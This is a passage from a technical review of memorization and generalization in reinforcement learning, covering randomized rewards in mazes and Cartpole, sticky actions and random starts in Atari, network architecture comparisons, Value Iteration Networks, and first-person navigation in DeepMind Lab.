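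These tasks have no objects whose rewards an experimenter could flip, since the reward usually changes smoothly with the state. Amy Zhang and colleagues therefore divided the state space into bins along one dimension, which in Cartpole is the angle of the pole. They mostly used three bins of equal size. Each bin had a probability p_rand of getting a random multiplier, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Whenever the state fell into that bin, the simulator multiplied the reward by this number. The multipliers stayed fixed for each training seed and differed between seeds. They used the original reward for evaluation.

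In one Cartpole level, for instance, the multipliers might be −0.5 when the pole leans left, 0.8 when it is near upright and 0.2 when it leans right. The agent should then keep the pole near upright, where it receives a reward of 0.8 per step. In another level, the upright multiplier might be −0.3, so the agent would lose reward at every step it kept the pole upright.

The multipliers average zero, so the average reward in a bin over many seeds is (1 − p_rand) times the original. Half of the true signal remains at p_rand = 0.5 and none remains at p_rand = 1, which corresponds to p = 0.5 in the mazes.

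They trained agents on 1 seed and on 100 seeds, with p_rand set to 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. With one seed, the Cartpole agents learned the random reward, most visibly when p_rand was 0.5 or 1. With 100 seeds, they ignored the noise and learned the true reward as long as there was some, but their performance collapsed at p_rand = 1. The results for Thrower were similar. One seed was easy to memorize and 100 were much harder, though the five single-seed runs also varied a lot.

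The Cartpole half of this result is weak because, as Amy Zhang and colleagues note, random multipliers often reward the same behavior as the original task. The original task rewards every step, so any policy that keeps the episode going does well. Even at p_rand = 1, at least one of three bins has a positive multiplier in seven draws out of eight, which gives the agent a reason to prolong the episode. A good score on the original reward could therefore come from the true signal or from random multipliers that happen to favor balancing. The paper's appendix describes Cartpole agents as performing quite well with all bins randomized, which is hard to reconcile with the collapse the main text reports for 100 seeds. Thrower does not have the same ambiguity, because random multipliers do not generally reward a good throw.

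It is also surprising that 100 seeds were too many to memorize, since three multipliers per seed make only 300 numbers and the maze agents memorized four signs in each of 1,000 levels. Amy Zhang and colleagues suggest that the network lacked the capacity. A simpler explanation for Cartpole is that the agent cannot tell which seed it is playing, so it cannot apply what it knows about that seed's multipliers, however large its network. The seed determines only the starting state, and once the cart has been moving for a while, the four numbers the agent observes reveal little about where it started. A maze agent can identify its level from the layout, which it sees at every step. The explanation for Cartpole works less well for Thrower, where the box identifies the level throughout the episode.

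Another experiment by Amy Zhang and colleagues suggests that both factors matter. An agent uncovers a hidden picture of a handwritten digit piece by piece and has to name the digit. Each picture's label is random with some probability. Here the picture itself identifies the level. The agents memorized the labels of 10,000 training pictures perfectly, but only after the researchers gave them a larger network.

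### Random rewards for language models

Since 2025 researchers have also trained language models with random rewards, for a different purpose. In the usual method, a model writes several answers to a mathematics problem, and a checking program gives each a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the checker with a coin toss. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on a standard set of problems rose by 21.4 percentage points with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with true rewards. With random rewards, models from two other families mostly gained nothing or got worse.

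These coin tosses cannot show whether a model memorizes rewards, because Shao and colleagues made a new toss for every answer. The same answer to the same problem could earn 1 on one occasion and 0 on the next, so even a model that remembered every past reward could not predict the next one, and its average reward would stay at one half whatever it wrote. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, drew their rewards in the same way and proved that such rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. A test of memorization needs random rewards that stay fixed for each problem, as the flipped signs stay fixed for each maze. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, came closer to this. They gave each problem a random whole number from 1 to 1,000 as its "correct" answer, and accuracy on benchmark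 problems fell 6.7 to 27.8% below that of the untrained model. That drop shows that false answers do harm, but not whether the model had learned them. It may have had little chance to, since, as *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out, training can reinforce a wrong answer only if the model produces it. A maze agent has a better chance of finding its random rewards, because wandering about an open room will sooner or later take it onto the bomb.

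Researchers still disagree about why freshly drawn random rewards can help. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to test problems that the Qwen model had already seen, and may have memorized, in earlier training, before it received any random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that this model could complete 54.6% of the problems in the standard set when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model, but treats the question as open. Mao and colleagues also found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model cannot have seen, although the results varied widely. One partly trained model gained 26.8 points on average, with most of the gain coming from four of its eight runs.

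## Random starts and sticky actions as remedy and as test

Well before 2018, researchers who tested agents on their training games knew that an agent could memorize a game. To guard against this, they usually made the game slightly unpredictable by varying where it started or interfering with some of the agent's actions, and they expected memorized solutions to fail as a result. Zhang and colleagues tried the same measures in their mazes. They added randomness during training to see whether agents would memorize less and, separately, after training to see whether agents that had memorized their levels would score lower.

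### Brute and the predictable Atari games

Most of these measures come from work on Atari games. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues) introduced a platform on which a program can play hundreds of them. The original console has no source of randomness. Some games computed a new pseudo-random number for every frame, even during the title screen, so a human player's delay before starting changed the game. *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) explains that this doesn't work for a program, which can start at the same instant every time. The same sequence of actions then produces exactly the same game.

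Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, describe a program called Brute that exploits this. Brute stores every episode it has played in a tree. The root is the start of the game, each branch is an action, and each node stands for the complete history up to that point. After an episode, Brute works backwards from the end and updates the value of each action it took:

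q(h, a) = r + max_b q(h′, b)

Here h is the history before action a, r is the reward that follows, and h′ is the history afterwards. Untried actions count as minus infinity, so q(h, a) is the highest total that any episode so far has earned from that point on. If one episode earned 50 points and another, which differed from the 30th action onward, earned 80, Brute replays the actions of the better episode and occasionally tries a different action.

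The stored histories include the screens, but in a deterministic game the actions already determine what the screens show, so Brute would play just as well without them. Even so, in a comparison that Bellemare and colleagues published in 2015, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

Machado and colleagues then made the games unpredictable with sticky actions. At every time step, with a probability of 25%, the simulator repeated the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. They compared Brute with DQN, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates the future return of each action from the screen. The scores are averages over the last 100 episodes of training:

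| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Brute's scores collapsed, while DQN's hardly changed. Brute has to reproduce a sequence exactly to return to a point it has reached before. If a sequence contains 20 changes of action and each takes effect on time with probability 0.75, all 20 will be on time in only 0.3% of episodes.

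Machado and colleagues concluded that sticky actions separate brittle, memorized solutions from robust ones. The experiment shows that DQN can learn without exact repetition. But both programs had trained with sticky actions before they were scored, and each game still began in the same state every time. DQN's stable scores are therefore weak evidence of how it would do in a level it had never played.

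### How the three kinds of randomness work

A stochastic policy gives each action a probability, and the agent draws its move at random according to these probabilities. Training tends to concentrate them on a single action. The entropy term in A3C's training objective counteracts this by adding a bonus in each state s:

β · H, where H = −Σ π(a|s) · ln π(a|s)

The sum is over all actions a, and π(a|s) is the probability of choosing a in s. H is 0 if the agent always makes the same move and ln 5 ≈ 1.61 if all five moves in the maze are equally likely. Zhang and colleagues drew β between 0.0001 and 0.05 for each agent, so the bonus was at most about 0.08 per step, while a diamond gave a reward of 1.

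Random starts change where an episode begins. In Atari games, researchers often have the agent do nothing for a random number of steps, typically up to 30. *First return, then explore* (2020) notes that with only 30 possible starting states, memorization is harder but still possible. In Freeway, waiting has no effect. Researchers have also started agents in the middle of games recorded from human players, but the scores are then hard to compare, since an agent that takes over late in a game of Pong can no longer score the full 21 points. Random starts are simpler in mazes. Zhang and colleagues had the simulator place the agent at a random location and left the walls, objects and rewards unchanged. If BASIC has 49 usable squares, five of which hold objects, the agent can start each level from any of 44 squares.

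Sticky actions come in two versions. Write a_t for the action the agent chooses at step t, A_t for the action the simulator carries out, and ζ for the stickiness. In what Zhang and colleagues call the default version,

A_t = a_t with probability 1 − ζ, and a_{t−1} with probability ζ.

In their alternative version,

A_t = a_t with probability 1 − ζ, and A_{t−1} with probability ζ.

The default version repeats the action the agent chose one step earlier, while the alternative repeats the action the simulator executed one step earlier. Suppose an agent has been moving down and starts choosing "right" at every step. In the default version, it moves right after a delay of at most one step. In the alternative, "down" can repeat many times, with an average delay of ζ/(1 − ζ) steps. The two versions are nearly the same at ζ = 0.25, with average delays of 0.25 and 0.33 steps, but at ζ = 0.99 the averages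 are 0.99 and 99 steps.

Zhang and colleagues took the default version from Machado and colleagues' printed formula. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, the Atari platform instead uses the alternative version, which repeats the previously executed action. The platform's standard setting is 0.25, the highest value at which human play-testers noticed no delay, and the Farama Foundation's v5 Atari environments also use it. Most of the maze experiments used 0.25 as well, so the mix-up matters only for the few that used much higher values.

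### Adding randomness during training

Every agent in the gridworld study had a stochastic policy and an entropy bonus, including those that mastered ten BASIC levels and failed in new mazes. That amount of randomness did not prevent memorization. It may have reduced memorization, but the study had no agents without the bonus for comparison.

Zhang and colleagues then trained agents with random starts, with a stickiness of 0.25, or with both. In BASIC, each measure alone slightly raised the return in new mazes, and combining them worked about as well. But the agents still fitted randomly flipped rewards almost perfectly.

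The flipped rewards were still easy to memorize because a random start changes the agent's position but not the objects' positions or rewards. An agent that recognizes the level from its objects can recall which ones are good no matter where it starts. Sticky actions don't add anything to memorize either.

In BLOCKS, combining random starts with sticky actions made it harder for agents to fit large sets of random levels. This may be because BLOCKS has obstacles and more squares than BASIC, so agents have to learn routes from many more places in every level. In TUNNEL, the measures did not significantly change the training return. The networks already struggled to fit large sets of random TUNNEL levels without them, which may have left less room for a further drop. Test return improved somewhat in both kinds of maze, but the agents still overfitted seriously. Cobbe and colleagues got more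 encouraging results from added randomness in their platform game.

A later paper, *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024), offers an explanation of why varied starts can help. Its example is a cross-shaped grid with the goal in the center. In each of four training levels, the agent starts on a different arm and the background has a different color. An agent that sees only the best route in each level can learn a rule such as "if the background is blue, go left", which doesn't help in a new level with a white background. If the agent also visits the other arms in every level, each color appears with all four moves, and only the agent's position on the cross predicts the right one.

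Weltevrede and colleagues proposed Explore-Go to get this effect without placing the agent by hand. Each training episode begins with a phase of pure exploration, and the agent then starts the task from wherever it ended up. In Four Rooms, a gridworld of four connected rooms, DQN agents trained this way did clearly better on new levels. Adding random moves to the agent's training data helped only slightly. It also made the agent's estimates of future return less accurate, and they suspect that this cancels part of the benefit, although they say their results do not fully prove it.

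This account also fits the small gains in BASIC. Random starts can break a false link between a level's appearance and the agent's moves, but ten levels still contain only ten arrangements of objects. An agent may need to see many more arrangements before it learns the reward value of a diamond.

### Adding randomness to the training levels as a test

Researchers had mostly used random starts and sticky actions for evaluation. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained agents without either method, then tested them with the randomness switched on, using the same levels the agents had trained on. If the methods can detect memorization, agents that fail in new mazes should also do badly in this test.

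Sticky actions and random starts did not reveal memorization in BASIC. Agents trained on ten levels kept a high return on those levels under either method or both, as did agents trained on 1,000 levels with heavily randomized rewards. An experimenter who saw only these scores would have thought the agents had learned the game.

Zhang and colleagues also tried stickiness values between 0 and 1 on agents trained on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 regular BASIC levels. In the default version, the return fell only slightly, even at very high stickiness. In the alternative version, it became negative as stickiness rose, because a maze agent's previous action at the start of an episode is "stay", and at a stickiness of 0.99 the simulator repeats it for most of the 200 steps. In both versions, the curves for the four training-set sizes were almost identical, although the return in new mazes rose from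 −0.1 to 2.1 as the training set grew from 10 to 10,000 levels.

Hausknecht and Stone had suggested the sensible standard that such randomness should lower the scores of memorizing agents without affecting those of other agents. Repeated actions came closest to meeting it in their Atari experiments. In the mazes, moderate stickiness lowered the scores of hardly any agents, while extreme stickiness in the alternative version lowered the scores of all of them.

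### Agent-1 and Agent-2 in the same maze

The paths of individual agents suggest how an agent can pass such a test and still fail in a new maze. Agent-1, which was trained on ten TUNNEL levels, never left its corner in a new maze. In one of its training levels, it starts in the top left and needs about 32 steps to collect both diamonds and reach the key.

With a stickiness of 0.25, Agent-1 needed about 46 steps in the same level. At one point it tried to turn right, but the simulator repeated its previous move and carried it one square too far up. It went back down and tried to turn right again, but the simulator repeated the downward move, so the agent overshot in the other direction. It still collected everything and lost only 0.03 for walking into walls, for a return of 2.07.

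The agent did about as well with a stickiness of 0.99. At that setting, the simulator ignores nearly all of the agent's current choices, but in the default version it carries out the choice from the step before, so the agent is in effect playing with a delay of one step. In a straight corridor, the delay makes no difference, because the previous choice and the current one are the same. At a corner, the agent bumps into the wall once, loses 0.01 and then turns. Zhang and colleagues give much the same explanation, saying that successive states are usually so similar that a move chosen for one also suits the other.

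A different starting point had a much larger effect. When Agent-1 started in the lower right of the same maze, with every wall and object unchanged, it stayed in that corner until time ran out. Its total before the time penalty was −1.34. Since it hadn't touched any object, it must have walked into a wall 134 times in 200 steps.

Agent-2, which had trained on 10,000 levels, started from the same place, took the red diamond within nine steps and then went for the key. It missed a point by leaving the blue diamond, though the only drawback to taking it would have been the extra time. From another start, in the lower left, it collected everything and earned the full 2.1.

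With sticky actions, a repeated move pushed Agent-2 onto the bomb, and it finished with a return of 1.09. In this pair of episodes, the agent that had memorized its mazes scored almost twice as much as the one that could navigate. Zhang and colleagues expect such accidents to happen about equally often to all agents. If so, averaging over many episodes would even them out, but the average would still favor neither agent.

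### The "soft" lookup table

Agent-1's episodes fit the "soft" lookup table that Zhang and colleagues describe, because it makes reasonable moves on and near its usual route but not in distant parts of the maze. They think the softness probably comes from training. A stochastic policy sometimes makes a random move, so Agent-1 had often strayed from its route and had learned how to get back. Sticky actions push it onto the same nearby squares. If this is right, the policy randomness meant to discourage memorization also prepares the agent for the sticky-action test for memorization.

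The Atari experiments by Hausknecht and Stone are consistent with this. They evolved two neural network agents, one in fully deterministic games and the other with a random action in one frame out of 200. Random actions at that rate drastically reduced the first agent's scores, while the second coped better. So a neural network is not automatically robust to small disturbances, and some randomness in training appears to help. These agents didn't learn by A3C, though, and they played quite different games, so the comparison is only suggestive.

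The soft table also explains why a random start can expose Agent-1. A distant start takes the agent to squares where it has had little practice, and it has no general knowledge of walls to fall back on. But random starts can expose only this weakness. Agent-3 had memorized random rewards but could navigate. It coped with a random start because the level stayed the same, including the signs it had memorized. An experimenter has to change the level to detect that kind of memorization.

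In BASIC, random starts failed to reveal memorization even in the agents trained on ten levels. A BASIC room has no inner walls where an agent could get stuck, and it is so small that an agent has probably crossed most of it during training. In TUNNEL, the evidence that random starts can reveal memorization comes mainly from Agent-1's hand-picked episode. In all three kinds of maze, the averages for agents trained on few levels differed widely between new mazes and familiar mazes with added randomness. So even where random starts cause some agents to fail, testing with them can badly understate how poorly those agents do in new mazes.

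### Starting from another agent's position

Starting positions can be a much harder test in other environments. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) trained 160 agents to control simulated robots, then started each agent in the middle of other agents' successful episodes. The robot and its surroundings were the same as in training, and the other agents had almost always been able to continue from these positions.

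In Humanoid, where the robot walks on two legs, agents trained with a common algorithm called PPO failed in 3.9% of ordinary episodes, but in 81.6% when they took over from other PPO agents. Agents trained with another algorithm, SAC, did better, failing in 0.92% of ordinary episodes and 38.0% of takeovers. SAC's entropy term encourages exploration, which Lan and colleagues think probably explains the difference. In Ant, whose four-legged robot doesn't fall over easily, failure rates stayed at or below about 10%.

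The videos suggest a cause that resembles Agent-1's problem. Each Humanoid agent had settled on its own fixed posture to keep its balance. When one agent took over from another, it first had to get the robot into its own posture, and the robot often fell before it could.

Lan and colleagues also used their test as a remedy by restarting SAC agents during training from states that the same agents had visited earlier. This reduced the failure rate to less than a third in most settings and did not hurt ordinary performance. The benefit was larger than that of random starts in the mazes, but the SAC agents faced an easier form of generalization because they had to handle new positions in a familiar environment rather than new levels.

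### When the tests agree

The return on training levels with added randomness does match the return in new mazes when agents have trained on enough levels and the rewards contain little noise. Zhang and colleagues based their estimates of about 100 levels for BASIC and more than 1,000 for TUNNEL on this match.

This agreement is not much help in practice, because the two measures agree when the agent has little or no generalization gap and diverge when the gap is large, which is when a test is most needed. The required number of levels also varies so much between BASIC and TUNNEL that an experimenter couldn't guess it for a new game. Checking whether the randomized score is trustworthy would require testing the agent on new levels, which would make the randomized score unnecessary.

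Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend separate test levels even for environments that are already random. If only the training levels are available, they prefer random starts to sticky actions in their mazes, because random starts at least require the agent to find its way from unfamiliar places. Machado and colleagues had preferred sticky actions for Atari games, because random starts leave the rest of the game deterministic, so a program like Brute can still do well. Random starts are also harder to implement in Atari games, because the simulator has no easy way to generate a valid starting state at random, whereas a maze simulator only has to pick an empty square.

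## Dense and convolutional networks on the same mazes

Agents trained on 1,000 regular BASIC levels learned the general rule even though their networks could have memorized that many levels. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the network's design favored the rule and repeated the experiments with a differently designed network.

### How the two kinds of network read a maze

In a dense network, every unit in a layer has its own weight for every number it receives from the layer below. A BASIC maze has 81 squares and seven channels (one for the walls, five for the objects and one for the agent), so the input has 567 numbers, and a first layer of 512 units has 567 · 512 = 290,304 weights. A convolutional layer applies each of its small filters at every position in the grid. With 64 filters of 3 by 3 squares, for example, it has 3 · 3 · 7 · 64 = 4,032 weights.

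Dense and convolutional networks learn differently from a few levels, because training never changes a weight whose input is always zero. Suppose the red diamond is equally likely to be in any of 49 squares. In ten levels, about 40 of these squares never contain it, so a dense network's weights for a red diamond in those squares keep their random starting values. After 100 levels, about six squares have still never contained the diamond, and after 1,000 practically none. A convolutional filter learns from a diamond in any square and responds in the same way to a diamond in a square where none appeared during training.

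A final layer still has to turn the filters' outputs into five action probabilities, and its weights usually differ by position. A convolutional network can therefore treat different arrangements of the same objects differently, which it must do to memorize levels.

### Returns for three families of network

Zhang and colleagues compared dense networks with two or three hidden layers, the convolutional networks of their other experiments, and larger convolutional networks with up to seven layers and up to 512 filters per layer. Each return is again an average over the top three of 20 agents. Without flipping, all three families reached 2.1 in training on any number of levels. The table shows their test returns in that case, and their training returns when every sign was random:

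| Training levels | Test, no flipping: dense | Convolutional | Larger convolutional | Training, p = 0.5: dense | Convolutional | Larger convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

The convolutional agents did about as well in new mazes after 1,000 training levels as the dense agents did after 10,000.

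The larger convolutional networks fitted 10,000 random levels better than the dense networks did, with a return of 1.6 compared with 1.3, and still got higher returns in new regular mazes. So the ordinary convolutional networks did not generalize better only because they had less room to memorize, and the amount a network can memorize does not predict its test return. Almost all the evidence about capacity comes from the 10,000-level results in the bottom row, because all three families were close to the maximum with fewer levels.

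### Does an object's position explain the difference?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to a regularity in the mazes. A diamond is worth 1 wherever it appears, which suits a filter that works the same way at every position. Random flipping breaks this regularity, because a diamond's value then depends on the level.

Their results partially check whether convolution helps an agent to judge objects or just helps it to walk to the key, a skill that agents can still learn when the rewards are random. If convolution mainly helped with walking, the convolutional agents should still have done better than the dense ones in new mazes after training at p = 0.5, but they did not. After 10 random levels, the dense agents averaged −0.4, the convolutional ones −0.6 and the larger convolutional ones −0.9. After 1,000 or more, the three families were within 0.2 of one another. This favors the explanation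 that convolution helps agents to judge objects, although BASIC is an empty room that requires little skill in walking.

The results with partial flipping are mixed. At p = 0.2, the convolutional networks kept their lead, with test returns of 0.9 and 1.1 after 100 levels compared with 0.4 for the dense ones. At p = 0.4 and 10,000 levels, the dense networks had the best test return, 0.8 compared with 0.5 and 0.6. The weak rule that remains at p = 0.4 is the same at every position, so convolution should have helped there too. Each return comes from three agents, so the reversal may be due to chance.

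The test also has a problem, because no general rule holds at p = 0.5. A more direct test, which the comparison did not include, would use a fixed rule that depends on position, for example that diamonds are good in the left half of every room and bad in the right half. Agents could learn this rule and apply it in new mazes, but the convolutional networks should lose some or all of their advantage.

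Zhang and colleagues call the match between network and task "compatibility" and acknowledge that it has no formal definition that covers a wide range of real problems. Without one, it is hard to predict which network will be compatible with a new task, and calling a network compatible because it performed best doesn't explain why it did.

### Filters, locality and size

The three families also differ in size and depth. By a rough count from the published designs, excluding output layers, the ordinary convolutional networks have 2,000 to 88,000 weights, the dense ones 356,000 to 2.7 million, and the largest convolutional one 7.6 million. Size alone can't explain the test returns, since networks at both ends of this range could do better than those in the middle. The image experiments give a cleaner comparison. The small Inception network (1.65 million weights) did far better on new pictures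 than the dense network with three hidden layers (1.74 million), though the two were about the same size.

Convolutional filters are local, meaning that each covers a small patch of the grid, and they share their weights across positions. A locally connected network also uses local filters, but with separate weights at each position. The maze experiments did not include such a network, though theorists have compared dense, locally connected and convolutional networks on simpler tasks.

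Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, analyzed pictures made of k patches with d numbers each. One patch, chosen at random, contains a signal with a plus or minus sign, the others contain noise, and the network has to report the sign. For networks that learn by methods like gradient descent, they proved that the number of training examples grows as follows:

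- convolutional: at most in proportion to k + d
- locally connected: at least in proportion to k · d
- dense: at least in proportion to k² · d

The dense network's expression has one factor of k because the network has to learn where the patches are, and another because it has to learn the signal separately in each patch. With k = 49 and d = 7, roughly the dimensions of a BASIC room, the three expressions equal 56, 343 and 16,807. These values are not predictions for the mazes, because the proofs do not specify the constants and concern a classifier that has to find a single signal.

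Weight sharing does not help in every task. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020), in *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks*, studied a task in which the answer depends on a few neighboring inputs at a fixed place, and locally connected networks learned it as well as convolutional ones. Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, found that sharing speeds up learning by a factor of exactly P when a task is the same at all P positions and the inputs at different positions are uncorrelated. When those inputs are correlated, the advantage can shrink, and a locally connected network may even be ahead early in training. However, Mori and Weber trained their networks on a new example at every step, so there was no fixed training set to memorize.

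In *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks*, Behboodi and Cesa (2024) derived bounds on the generalization gap and found that some weight-sharing schemes that don't match the task's symmetry can have bounds similar to those of schemes that do. This complicates the explanation based on position, because part of the benefit might come from weight sharing itself, though a small gap doesn't guarantee a good test return.

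### Value Iteration Networks

In *Value Iteration Networks*, published two years before the maze study, Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016) built a much more specific assumption into a network. They argued that ordinary networks only react to what they observe, whereas finding a way through a new map takes planning.

Their network imitates value iteration, a standard planning algorithm that computes how much future reward an agent can expect from each square. It starts with a value V of zero everywhere and repeats two steps:

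Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′|s, a) · V(s′)

V(s) = max_a Q(s, a)

R is the reward for action a in square s, P is the probability of landing in square s′, and the sum is over all squares s′. Suppose entering the goal gives a reward of 1, other moves give nothing, and γ is 0.9. After one round, the squares next to the goal have a value of 1. After two rounds, the squares two steps away have a value of 0.9, and after three rounds, those three steps away have 0.81. The agent can then reach the goal by always moving to the neighboring square with the highest value.

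On a grid, each round of value iteration is a convolution, since the value of a square depends only on its neighbors and the rule is the same everywhere. A Value Iteration Network first uses a small convolutional network to turn the map into a grid of rewards. It then applies one 3 by 3 filter per planning action, takes the maximum over the actions, and feeds the result back through the same filters, for a total of K rounds. K has to be large enough for information to travel from the goal to the agent, and Tamar and colleagues chose 10, 20 and 36 rounds for maps 8, 16 and 28 squares wide. The network then uses the Q values at the agent's square to pick a move. The designers fixed this structure, but the network learned the filters and rewards by ordinary training, including negative rewards at obstacles and a positive one at the goal.

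Tamar and colleagues trained it mainly by imitation, on 5,000 random maps with seven shortest paths each, and separately by reinforcement learning. They compared it with plain convolutional networks on maps that neither had seen. The figures are the percentages of attempts that reached the goal:

| Training method | Map size | Value Iteration Network | Plain convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
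| Imitation | 8 × 8 | 99.6 | 97.9 |
| Imitation | 16 × 16 | 99.3 | 87.6 |
| Imitation | 28 × 28 | 97.0 | 74.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 8 × 8 | 90.9 | 86.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 16 × 16 | 82.5 | 33.1 |

Both networks are convolutional, so the difference in results must come from something else in their design. That design difference hardly matters on small maps, which fits the good results of ordinary convolutional networks in BASIC.

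The plain networks' failures are not clear cases of memorization, though. In reinforcement learning on the larger maps, the plain network struggled to train even with twice as many rounds, so its 33.1% may partly reflect slow learning. A separate experiment, in which the agent steers a particle between obstacles, directly compares performance on training and new layouts. After training on 200 layouts, the Value Iteration Network stopped an average of 0.30 from the goal in training layouts and 0.35 in new ones, compared with 0.39 and 0.59 for the plain network. The Value Iteration Network had an advantage here because its filters began with weights that already described moves on a grid.

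Tamar and colleagues also let the filters differ from round to round, which gives the network more weights but keeps its structure. On 16 by 16 maps, the success rate fell from 99.3% to 95.6% with all the training data and from 98.2% to 91.9% with a fifth of it. Reusing the filters evidently matters more when data are scarce. The version with separate filters still did much better than the plain network, which had a success rate of 87.6%, so the rest of the planning structure helps too.

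*Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) notes that such a network can plan in new grids as long as they look similar to the training grids and moves have similar local effects. *Value Propagation Networks* (2018) developed this type of network further, with planning modules that were trained by reinforcement learning on small maps and then handled larger, unseen ones.

A Value Iteration Network would probably be bad at memorizing flipped rewards, because in the gridworld version the part that assigns rewards uses only a 5 by 5 neighborhood of each square, which often wouldn't be enough to identify the level. The larger convolutional networks in the maze study could memorize such rewards, but they still learned the general rule when there was one.

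### How researchers now read the random-label result

The larger convolutional networks seem to favor some solutions without ruling out the others, which Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls a soft inductive bias. Wilson shows that simple linear models can also fit noise perfectly and still predict reasonably well. He concludes that the random-label result never required a new theory of generalization, because a flexible model with a preference for simple solutions is enough to explain it.

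Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, a preliminary paper by three philosophers, think this leaves something unexplained. Classical learning theory considers the whole class H of models that a learning method might return. If H has limited capacity and the training set is large enough, then with high probability

|training error of h − true error of h| ≤ ε for every h in H

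where the true error is the error rate on new examples from the same source. A network that fits random labels has a training error near zero and a true error near that of guessing, so no small ε can hold for its class. The theorem remains true, but it can't explain why the same network does well with true labels.

Newer explanations, including Wilson's, appeal to forms of simplicity in the individual model that training selects, such as small weights, smoothness or a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that they know of no comparable theorem connecting these properties to good predictions. A description that is short in one language may be long in another. Even the number of parameters can mislead, since the curves sin(αx) have a single parameter but form a class of infinite capacity. Calling a preferred model "simple" therefore does not show that the preference is good.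 Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss several ways to fill this gap, including giving up on a general principle and asking which preferences suit a particular kind of data.

Zhang and colleagues' idea of compatibility is a local explanation of this kind. It is easy to apply to mazes because the experimenters wrote the generator and know that a diamond's value does not depend on its position. With photographs, researchers first have to discover the relevant regularities.

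### What carries over to agents

The argument against the classical explanation also applies here if each level counts as one example, since the generator draws levels independently. Agents trained on 1,000 levels with random signs earned 2.0 in training. No agent could average more than about 0.1 on further levels of the same kind, so their gap would be at least 1.9. An upper bound on the gap that holds for every policy these agents can learn and every kind of level must be at least that large, which is too loose to be useful for regular mazes, where the gap after training on 1,000 levels was 0.1.

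The newer explanations are harder to transfer to agents. A classifier that fits its training set labels every picture in it correctly, but an agent can earn the full return in a level without visiting most of its squares, as Agent-1 did in its TUNNEL mazes. Many policies earn the same perfect return and differ only in the unvisited squares, and the one the agent learns depends on where it happened to explore as well as on the network and the training method. In the image study, Zhang and colleagues had shown that the usual training method picks the solution with the smallest weights for linear models with a fixed data set. That result doesn't cover an agent whose data change whenever its policy does.

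A low training return is also harder to interpret than a low training accuracy. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent may settle for a mediocre strategy because it explored too little or because the training method failed to find a better one. The returns of 1.3, 1.2 and 1.6 on 10,000 random levels may therefore reflect how well each family explored and trained, as well as how much it could store.

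An agent's actions matter at test time even when its training data is fixed. On new 28 by 28 maps, Tamar and colleagues' imitation-trained Value Iteration Network chose a different move from the expert in 11% of cases. A third network, with filters as wide as the whole map, did so in 9% of cases but reached the goal in only 76.6% of attempts, compared with 97% for the Value Iteration Network. Tamar and colleagues explain that the Value Iteration Network made its errors on less important parts of the route. Classifier theory deals with averages over single decisions, which don't capture this difference.

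## First-person mazes in DeepMind Lab

Unlike the gridworld agents, which saw the whole maze, an agent with a first-person view has to work out where it is and remember where it has been. In a new maze, it can save time later by remembering what it found while exploring. Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018) asked whether agents learn to do this in *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*. Their study appeared in February, two months before the gridworld study, and took its task from earlier work in which agents were trained and tested in the same mazes.

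### Returning to a goal in a familiar maze

*Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, the earlier work by Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), trained A3C agents in DeepMind Lab, a simulator that shows mazes from a first-person view. The agent starts in a random place and looks for a goal worth 10 points. Each time it reaches the goal, it reappears somewhere else in the same maze and can collect the points again, until time runs out. The best strategy is to explore until it finds the goal, then return straight to it as often as possible.

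The walls never changed between episodes. In some mazes the goal also stayed in one place throughout training, while in others it moved at the start of each episode and stayed there until the episode ended. Some agents reacted only to the current image. Others had a recurrent network, which can keep information from earlier steps by passing some of its internal values on to the next one. The best of these also learned to predict the distance to the surfaces in view, which gave them something to learn from between rewards.

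The following figures are average times in seconds over 100 test episodes, for the best single agent of each type:

| Maze | Goal | No memory: first find | No memory: later finds | Memory and distance prediction: first find | Memory and distance prediction: later finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Always the same | 8.8 | 8.7 | 5.9 | 5.4 |
| Large | Always the same | 24.2 | 22.9 | 10.9 | 11.0 |
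| Small | New each episode | 11.0 | 9.9 | 14.0 | 7.1 |
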